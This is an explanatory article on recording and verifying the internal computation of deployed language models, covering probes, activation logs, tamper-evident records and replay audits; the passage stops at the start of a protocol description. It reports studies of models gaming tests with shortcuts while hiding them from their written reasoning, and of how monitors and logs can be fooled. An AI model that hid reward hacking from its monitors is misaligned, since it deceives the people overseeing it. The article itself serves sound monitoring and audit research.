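# Measuring the internal computation of deployed AI systems, and stating what was measured

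## What happens inside a running model, and what would it mean to measure it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it runs a long calculation whose intermediate results are numbers, often hundreds of millions of them for one request. Users never see these numbers, but whoever runs the model can record them. Some developers now read a few of them in live products to try to catch misuse or misbehaviour that the text alone does not reveal. Auditors and lawmakers would also like to rely on these readings. Whether they can depends on what the numbers are and how much one can infer from them about what the model was doing.

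### One token's way through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose settings are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the transformer's design using the phrase "So long and thanks for", which the model has to continue.

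Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the network looks up a list of numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix, and combines it with a code for the token's position. The list has a fixed length, d, which was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and is 4,096 in Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

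The list then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more of them by Jurafsky and Martin's count. No layer replaces the list. Each one computes two updates and adds them on, so that every token has a running total from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer ℓ in one line:

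$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Here h is the list of d numbers, and each Δ is an update of the same length.

The attention update carries information from one token to another. From each token's list the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists. To update token i, it compares i's query with the key of every token j up to and including i:

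$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. d_k is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and a final matrix converts the sum back to length d. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices.

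In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", high attention weights on "chicken" and "road" can bring information from both into the list for "it", since at that point the sentence could still have ended in "too wide". The feedforward update, by contrast, uses only one token's list. Because attention runs only backwards, the last token is the only one whose list can draw on the whole text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* argues that this makes the last token the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

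At the top of the stack, another matrix converts the last token's list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, a step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the prediction head. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a lead of two points makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as another. Software outside the network then picks either the most likely token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities. With a random draw, the same calculation can yield "all" on one occasion and "the" on another. The chosen token is added to the text and the network runs again. Each run is called a forward pass.

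The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and request until the developer changes the model. The lists are activations, and each request produces its own. In a model of Gaperon's size, one token produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in the residual stream, counting the stream once per layer and excluding everything inside the layers. A thousand-token prompt produces about 131 million.

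These numbers have no labels. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Single units in a network tend to respond to several kinds of thing. The network's method also need not resemble a human one. A small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would carry. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

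### Why the written reasoning is not enough

Many models now write out their reasoning in readable language before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is useful but is not the internal computation itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from several competing laboratories, calls it a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

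A chain of thought consists of sampled tokens, like any other output. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the forward pass that produces it computes 100,000 or more numbers. Later tokens attend to the text, so it can be part of how the model arrives at an answer, but the architecture does not guarantee that the text describes that process accurately.

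Experiments support this to differing degrees. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without artificial hints, asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. This method misses unfaithful reasoning that leads to consistent answers.

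Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for, such as writing code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while traits associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

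This is one small run, and the effect may not be general. In 2026, OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several of its models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability. However, it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

A developer can at least try to avoid grading the reasoning. It is harder to avoid making the model better at prediction, which seems to matter too. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues tracked how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as base-model perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.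 A perplexity of 4 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI progress, and pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, is meant to lower it. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. The ability to control the reasoning text can grow with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that models wrote.

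Wang and colleagues rightly call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning down faithfully. Their study does support the claim that the more a model can do within its forward passes, the less its text has to contain. Evidence from particular systems is consistent with this. OpenAI's system card for its model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the residual stream through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, concludes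 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Quantity, instrument, error and construct

If the text is not enough, one can examine the activations themselves. This is measurement, so the vocabulary of measurement is useful here.

Suppose a parent takes a child's temperature to find out whether the child has an infection. The quantity is the body's temperature where the thermometer touches it, the instrument is the thermometer, and the error is the difference between the displayed temperature and the true one, perhaps a tenth or two of a degree. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measured quantity stands for the thing people name when they report it, which here is infection. A more exact thermometer would not improve construct validity, because a child who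 has sat in a hot car can have a temperature of 39°C without an infection, and a child with an infection can have a temperature of 36.8°C after taking paracetamol.

The Google run has the same structure. Suppose someone had tried to measure how much the model cheated by counting the words for cheating in its reasoning. They would have measured a real quantity with almost no error, but that count fell by 61% while cheating, judging by the solutions, increased.

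Activations are an unusually clear quantity to measure because they are already numbers in a computer's memory, which software can copy exactly. The instrument is often a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, and its arithmetic is also known. The error is harder to interpret, because people can compute a probe's error rate only against examples that somebody has labelled "deceptive" or "honest". The rate measures how often the probe disagrees with those labels, so it also depends on construct validity, or whether the labels capture the property they name, even though people quote it as if it were the tolerance on a thermometer.

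*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect observables and expects each to draw on a different tradition. Hardware signals would use metrology, the science of units and calibration, while behaviour such as scheming would use something closer to psychometrics. Activations fit awkwardly into both categories, because they are read like a voltage but interpreted like an answer on a personality test. The paper also draws on the representational theory of measurement, which holds that a scale is meaningful only if relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things measured. A probe score of 0.8 does not imply that the model was twice as deceptive as at 0.4, and without further work it may not even imply that the model was more deceptive.

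### Five kinds of claim

Statements about the inside of a model tend to treat a measured number as if it were the thing the number is named after. It helps to sort these statements. This reference sorts them into five kinds, a classification of its own that no standard defines.

Suppose a company gives a coding model a bug report. The model returns a patch with a note that all tests now pass, and a probe meant to detect shortcuts runs while the model works. Here are five things someone might say about the response.

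| Kind of claim | What someone might say |
|---|---|
| Execution | The model that the developer named ran on this bug report and produced this patch. |
| Reading | The shortcut probe gave 0.91 at layer 20, on the last token of the bug report. |
| Meaning | The 0.91 shows that the model represented a shortcut: a way to pass the tests without repairing the bug. |
| Cause | That representation made a difference to the patch. |
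| Absence | The model that wrote the patch has no hidden objective. |

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Even if the right model ran, a fault in the logging software may have taken the score from layer 21 or from another customer's request. Even if the score is exactly 0.91 at layer 20, the probe may respond only to the word "tests", because that word appeared throughout the examples of shortcuts in its training data. Even if the model did represent a shortcut, it may have done so only as a reader of the bug report might notice one, and it might have written the same patch without that representation. Testing this requires changing the activation during a run and checking whether the patch changes. Even if the representation shaped the patch as the probe's score indicated, the model may also have a hidden objective that this bug report did not trigger.

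The first four claims concern one response. A good enough record of that response, with the means to run it again, could in principle settle the first two. The absence claim, that the model has no hidden objective, covers every input the model might ever receive, most of which nobody will try.

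## What can be recorded while a model runs?

Suppose the customer who sent in the bug report complains a month later that the patch only silenced the tests. The company wants to know whether the shortcut probe really gave 0.91 at layer 20, and what else was happening inside the model at the time. What it can find out depends on what it stored while the model was running.

### The size of a full record

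Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and store each number in 2 bytes:

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB per token}$$

The token itself fits in 4 bytes, so its record is more than 300,000 times as large. Recording a thousand-token response takes 1.3 gigabytes, and recording a billion tokens takes about 1.3 petabytes.

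This leaves out attention. In every layer, each attention head (one of the parallel copies of the attention step) computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. *TokenSeek* (2026), a paper on training memory, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 128 heads and a width of 7,168, running on a text of 4,096 tokens. One layer then has 128 × 4,096², or about 2.1 billion, attention weights, compared with 29 million numbers in the residual stream. About half of the weights are zero because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but the rest still outnumber the numbers in the residual stream by more than thirty to one.

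Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over 3 billion tokens. The compressed recording took up about 33 terabytes. Building Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of tools for reading the Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. According to the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), those tools cover three places in every layer of models in five sizes.

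Rounding to 8 bits helps a little, by halving the 1.3 petabytes to 650 terabytes. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so software has to store a scale factor with the rounded numbers. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) measured how much worse models predict text when they continue from a residual stream rounded this way. With one scale factor for a whole batch, the loss rose by 5.79 to 9.03 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 300. With a separate factor for each token, the loss rose by at most 0.046 nats, or about 5% in perplexity.

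Activations also have to be copied off the chip without delaying the model. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not expose internal states by itself, but *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that does. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster recorder. It copies each chosen activation into a buffer on the graphics chip, and a separate process moves the copy to ordinary memory while the model keeps running. Recording the residual stream at every layer slowed live serving by about 6% on average under moderate load. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so the slowdown may be different for the largest systems.

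This works as long as the link between the chip and ordinary memory can keep up with the recording. In a test that only processed prompts, Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 recording points, including attention patterns, and overhead was 575% to 726%. When the link falls behind, an operator can either make users wait or stop recording some requests. One of the recorder's built-in rules drops the most recent requests from the log. The log's gaps then fall at the busiest times, so it is not a random sample of the traffic.

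Goodfire explains that serving software also joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, cuts long prompts into pieces and may spread one model over eight chips. The recorder must match each row to its request and token, or the company's 0.91 may come from another customer's prompt.

### Recording less

The table compares five options that need less storage for the same 80-layer model. The figures are based on a billion tokens in a million responses, one probe with a 2-byte score per token, and a 32-byte commitment for each response. A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, used later to check whether anyone has altered it.

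| What the company stores | Approximate size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for a random 1 in 1,000 responses | 1.3 TB | Any particular response, in 999 cases out of 1,000 |
| One layer, for every response | 16 TB | Everything below that layer |
| Probe scores only | 2 GB | The activations that produced the scores |
| Commitments only | 32 MB | The data itself |
| Enough to replay every run | 4 GB, plus settings | Any direct reading of the original run |

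A random sample works well for measuring the traffic as a whole, such as how often the probe fires, but it is likely to miss rare events. If one response in 100,000 contains the behaviour of interest, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a response.

Someone with the model's weights and one layer's lists for the whole text can recompute every layer above it, because each layer works only from the lists produced by the layer below. *Cache the Encoder Within* (2026) uses this to save work by storing one layer's state for a document, at 8 KiB per token in the model Qwen3-8B, and letting the model resume from there. The lower the stored layer, the more of the computation one can recover. If the company stores the tokens themselves, which are the input to the lowest layer, it has a replay log from which every layer can be recomputed.

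Summaries also save space. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) kept neuron values for each prompt for only a subset of the concepts it studied, and kept counts and averages for the rest. The values for the subset took 147 gigabytes, while values for all the concepts would have taken 890. Averages are fine for research on concepts, but nobody can recover the value for one prompt from an average over many, so they are useless for a complaint about one patch.

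Probe scores take up little storage, and an operator may need nothing else for a live alarm. But an operator that stores only a score, such as 0.91, cannot later run a better probe on the same activations or check whether the score came from layer 20 or layer 21.

A commitment is useful only when someone produces the data and an auditor recomputes the fingerprint. If the company has deleted the activations, it must regenerate them exactly, since a change in the last digit of one number gives a completely different fingerprint. A commitment can also leak what a user typed, because someone who suspects a particular short question can compute its fingerprint and compare.

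For most purposes, the replay log seems to offer the best tradeoff, especially alongside probe scores and a small random sample of full recordings. The company could use the sample to check whether its replays reproduce what the original runs computed.

### What a replay needs

To run the model again as it ran the first time, the company needs a record of six things:

- **The weights version.** This means the exact file, including any fine-tuned additions and the number format. The company also has to keep the file after it retires the model.
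- **The exact input.** The log must hold the tokens themselves, with the hidden system prompt, the chat formatting and whatever text the model's tools returned.
- **The sampling seed.** The seed fixes the random draws that turn probabilities into tokens. The temperature and other sampling settings belong with it.
- **The software.** This includes the recording code. Yu and colleagues found that recording most activations left the output identical to the last bit. Recording queries or keys in a 16-bit format changed it slightly, because the recorder kept the software from merging steps that it would otherwise have run together.
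- **The hardware.** Both the type of chip and the way the operator split the model across chips can matter.
- **The batch composition.** The other requests in a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and with rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. A complete replay log for one customer may therefore need information about the requests of others.

The seed matters less than the others if the log also includes the model's output. The company can then feed the finished transcript back in and read the activations without any random draws. Goodfire collected its data this way because a model processes finished text much faster than it generates new text. The company still needs the seed to check that the model would have produced that output.

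*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the exact input matters to monitors trained to detect when a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Monitors trained on a replay of the exact tokens did almost as well as those trained on the live state. The researchers then altered the transcripts, trained a new monitor on each altered version, and scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the model Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 on the original transcripts, 0.95 when the same words were in a different chat format, and 0.88 after a light paraphrase.

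Losing the formatting therefore seems to reduce a monitor's performance only slightly, on average. But Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each kind of mismatch, while the company has one fixed probe, so their experiment does not show that the company's probe would give 0.91 again. Even with all six items on the list, a replay may differ slightly from the original run, which matters once an outsider wants to check it.

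### Logs that reveal tampering

Whatever the company stores, it may want to show later that nobody changed it. The usual method is a log whose entries form a chain and carry signatures. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.* Family*, sets out a version for the actions of AI agents. For each new record the software does the following:

1. It writes the record in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. The record includes its position in the log and the hash of the record before it. A hash is a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same one.
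2. It computes the hash of the new record, which the next record will include.
3. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

Writing e for the hash and s for the signature, record number i gets

$$e_i = \text{SHA-256}(i,\ \text{data}_i,\ e_{i-1}), \qquad s_i = \text{Sign}(i,\ \text{data}_i,\ e_{i-1})$$

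If an employee without the private key changes 0.91 to 0.19 in record 500, the signature on that record no longer matches, and record 501 still contains the old hash. Deleting record 500 also breaks the chain at record 501.

The company itself, however, has the key, so it can change record 500, sign it again, and rewrite every later record to match. The new log will pass every check. The company can also delete the most recent records, and the remaining chain will still be valid. An outsider can detect either change only by holding something from the original log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists a later record or a periodic attestation of the chain's latest hash. An operator might therefore deposit that hash with an outside body every hour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that a log run by the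 operator may reveal tampering, but a reader must still trust the operator.

Once the hash is deposited outside the company, the log shows that nobody has changed the entries since then, but not that they were true or complete when the company wrote them. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for signed records of AI decisions, states that "a valid signature does not make a producer honest." If the recording software wrote 0.19 in the first place, every hash and signature still verifies.

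Checking the same log more carefully cannot fix this, as Huang (2026) proves in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. Suppose two runs leave the same record but differ in some property, such as whether the model made a call that is missing from the log. A checker that sees only the record gets the same input for both runs and gives the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

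### Who wrote the record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters in practice by examining the records of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record as well.

A survey of sixteen agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. A language model judged each framework and had to quote the source code for each verdict. Three frameworks keep an append-only log, but the harness itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. To test what a hash chain would add, the researchers added one to a harness called aider, then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs despite the false records.

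Records can also be misleading by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 runs, and the records of all 19 look complete.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice that a record had been altered. They took 115 records and made a copy of each in which they removed, changed or invented one item. They revised the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could identify the altered one no better than chance. Three models and a panel of people then examined the records one at a time, with the panel's verdict decided by majority.

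| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

The best reader, Claude Sonnet 5, missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught most of them, but largely because it flagged records indiscriminately. The same three models could not reliably tell whether the records were true, even though they understood them well enough to name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs.

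To detect alterations in the harness's record, the researchers ran a separate program outside the harness that logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then used simple rules to compare this log with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. In a test where the researchers had fixed all the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

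In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. When they added more exceptions after reading the records, it flagged one clean record. The later test is a fairer measure of the comparison, though it used only three harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

The ledger is also reliable only if its keeper is honest. In this study, the model's provider had its own copy of all 708 calls in the later test, and each copy matched the ledger exactly. Activations can't be checked this way because the residual stream never leaves the provider's machines, so no second party has a copy. The provider could confirm an agent's messages, but it is also the party making the claim about activations. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) proposes protected receipts for a model's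 intermediate values, written as the model uses them. However, the proposal assumes trusted instrumentation, and an outside auditor would still have to decide whether to trust the provider's instruments.

### Draft formats for evidence records

Two proposals from 2026 would standardise signed records so that different auditors could check them with different software. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". Neither proposal is a standard, and both are intended to be informational only.

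Msebenzi's draft dates from July 2026 and expires on 29 January 2027. It requires anyone who checks a log to return one of three verdicts. *Valid* means every check passed. *Invalid* means the checker found the key but the record failed verification with it, for example because the signature did not match. *Unverifiable* means the checker could not finish, perhaps because it could not obtain the key. Software must treat the last two as failures but report them separately.

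The separation is sensible, but the draft oddly counts a broken chain as unverifiable. A log from which someone has deleted a record therefore gets the same result as an intact log whose key server is down, so an auditor should not assume that "unverifiable" means a technical fault.

The draft also lists what a valid record does not prove, first of all which model, prompt or software produced the action. The record only partly supports a claim that the action was executed, because it shows only that the operator has committed to a statement that the action took place.

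Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, proposes a signed receipt for a single decision to let a request through to a model or block it. The draft dates from August 2026 and expires on 9 February 2027. Each receipt holds a hash of the request, the model's name, the outcome and a time. Chueayen acknowledges that a receipt does not show when the issuer signed it, whether the named model ran, or whether the issuer left out other decisions.

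Neither format has a place for activations. Msebenzi defines five kinds of event, all actions such as running a command or editing a file, and Chueayen requires checkers to reject any receipt with an unlisted field. The company could sign its probe scores with the same cryptography, but it would have to design its own record format.

### Reading a substitute model

Outsiders usually cannot record anything inside a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no developer of a closed model is known to provide its internal states. One proposed workaround is to run an open model on the same inputs and record its internal states instead.

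agairola, in *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years*, describes planning such a product. Businesses that use Claude or GPT would "shadow-audit" them through an open model, with a tool that turns activations into words. The plan failed on a simple point: the tool for Llama reads Llama, not Claude. agairola now presents the product as an aid for debugging prompts during development.

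The objection applies whenever an open model stands in for a closed one. The two models have different weights, and usually a different number of layers and a different width, so layer 20 of one has no counterpart in the other. A score of 0.91 from the open model supports a reading claim about that model only, even if both models write the same patch. Huang's proof applies here too. If the closed model produces the same output from the same input in two runs but represents a shortcut in only one, the open model receives the same text both times and gives the same reading, so the reading cannot distinguish the two runs.

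A substitute might still be informative if models tend to work alike. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model's answer favoured yes, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. Between open and closed models, the median r² (the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's results predict) was 0.669 for the answers and 0.404 for the shifts.

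Part of the difference between those two figures is an artefact, because models that both answer correctly will agree. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² for the answers was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no. The open model therefore appears to be a worse substitute on answers than the overall figure suggests, and it still leaves more than half of the variation in reasons unexplained.

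Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns agreed closely between open models (median r² of 0.904), but an open model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to a closed model (median of 0.001). They tested classification tasks with one-word answers and had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not give users the probabilities that the method needs. An open model used as a substitute for a closed one can still flag something suspicious in a transcript, as any monitor that reads text can. It can also suggest what to look for inside the closed model, but only someone with access to that model's internals can look.

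## How can an outsider check that the recorded computation is the one that ran?

To answer the customer's complaint, the company can give an auditor its records: the bug report, the patch, the name of the model and a probe score of 0.91 at layer 20. The auditor did not see the model run, however, and the company may have served a cheaper model while logging the expensive one, or an attacker may have altered the reply before it reached the customer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns of both substitution and tampering, and notes that a user cannot reliably detect either by judging the output, even when the output is good.

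To check the record, an auditor can run the model again, demand randomly chosen pieces of the original computation, rely on a signature from the chip, or verify a mathematical proof. These methods differ greatly in how much work they require, whom the auditor has to trust, and what a successful check establishes.

### Running the model again

The most direct check is recomputation. The company gives the auditor the weights and the replay log, and the auditor runs the model on the logged input and compares the results with the record. But the results often differ slightly even when the record is accurate. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which software always picks the most likely token.

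*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the way computers add numbers with limited precision. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the same kind of rounding error occurs in the last ones. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and from then on the two runs produce different texts.

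A single entry in one of a transformer's matrix products is a sum of thousands of terms. A graphics chip splits the sum among many small units and then combines their partial results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains what determines the order:

- **The chip.** On Nvidia's A100, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total in one step, and one instruction chains two such steps. Software cannot change this order, and other generations of chip use a different one. Chips also approximate exponentials and square roots from built-in tables that vary by design.
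- **The software.** Above that level, a library chooses a routine, called a kernel, according to the shape of the matrices. The batch size is part of the shape, so a request that shares the chip with three others may go through a different kernel from one that shares it with thirty.

Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and a similar program, Hugging Face Transformers, and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and method of splitting the model across chips stayed the same. Two cards of the same type, rented from different companies, also gave identical results.

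The exceptions were a few kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. These kernels let several units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the order varies from run to run. For this reason, runs of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model Goodfire recorded, did not repeat exactly. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B repeated exactly with one kernel but not with another.

Cankaya's results also ease a privacy problem with replay logs, which may need to include information about other customers' requests. In the experiments, the words in neighbouring requests never affected the first request. Only the number of requests affected it, along with their lengths when a server mixes reading prompts with generating text. When the server doesn't mix the two, the company can therefore log one extra integer per forward pass, without showing the auditor what other customers wrote.

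With these facts on record, the auditor can require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. With a tolerance, a dishonest provider could hide a message in its choices among nearly equal tokens, or run unreported requests in the same batch, and blame any discrepancy on rounding. Statistical tests can limit how much a provider hides this way, but they cannot reduce it to zero. An exact comparison also makes rounding errors useful as evidence, because if the provider misstates the chip or the software, the last digits usually won't match.

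Batch size does not always affect the digits of the result. When Cankaya's test models read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, it stopped having an effect, so a checker could not have used the digits to detect a false batch size. Some developers remove the dependence on purpose. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that give the same answer at every batch size, which reduced throughput by about 20% by Cankaya's account, and DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for text generation in its V4 model. Such kernels make replay easier but also remove the numerical evidence of how many requests were in the batch.

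An auditor may not own the same chips as the company. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and compared its results with those from real chips running Qwen3-4B. In the feedforward block, every intermediate number matched on all four types of chip tested. In the attention block, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched at a length of 4,000 tokens. The program covers only Nvidia chips, and on the H100 generation, very short texts sometimes go through proprietary kernels that it does not imitate. It also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya expects to be able to add them without modelling new arithmetic.

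Recomputation also gives the auditor all the activations, so the auditor can run the shortcut probe on them and check whether the score is 0.91. To make the activations checkable without storing them, Cankaya suggests keeping a hash of one list late in the computation, such as the last layer's list for the last token. Nearly everything earlier in the computation feeds into that list, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the earlier computation matches too. But the probe reads from the residual stream without adding to it, so the hash doesn't depend on the score the company recorded, and the auditor has to recompute that score separately.

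For this check, the auditor, or at least a machine that both sides trust, must hold the weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. The auditor can then state that the named model, run on this input with this software and type of chip, gives exactly the numbers on record. This does not strictly prove that the run took place on the day in question, but if the company handed over the hash at the time, it is hard to see how it could have obtained the hash without doing the run.

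### How many records to check

Nobody will rerun a billion tokens to audit a company, and random sampling makes it unnecessary. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false, and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a true record, so the probability of missing every false one is

$$P(\text{all missed}) = (1-f)^n$$

If a company falsifies one record in a hundred (f = 1%), its chance of getting through 300 checks (n = 300) undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Keeping that chance at 5% takes roughly 3/f checks, so a company that falsifies one record in a thousand would need to be checked about 3,000 times.

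The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so three hundred checks give the same assurance about a million responses as about a billion. Cankaya uses this to estimate how much computation it would take to audit a large service. Checking 3,200 sequences gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. If each sequence has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, the checks take about one part in 100,000 of the computation that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, might handle in a day. In theory, three server processors could do this in 24 hours, but Cankaya would multiply that estimate by at least ten to allow for imitating the chips' rounding.

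The formula depends on three conditions that are easy to break. First, the company must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Second, every check of a false record must detect that it is false. If a check detects false records only half the time, the relevant fraction is f/2, and the chance of missing everything in the first example rises from 5% to 22%. Third, the log must include the bad runs, because a company that leaves them out will pass any number of checks on the rest.

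A random sample will almost certainly miss the disputed patch, so the customer's auditor should ask for the record for that patch. Random checks are meant to deter a company that might cheat on a noticeable share of its traffic. Cankaya has such a company in mind, one that complies only when the risk of being caught is high.

### Opening a few entries at random

An auditor can also check part of a single computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to everything it computed and then reveals a few entries it did not choose.

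The commitment is a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the intermediate values, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte hash, the root, remains. To open one value later, the provider reveals the value and the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the path to the root. For a thousand-token prompt in a model of Gaperon's size, a tree over the 131 million numbers in the residual stream has 27 levels, so opening one number takes 27 neighbouring hashes, or 864 bytes.

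The protocol runs as follows:

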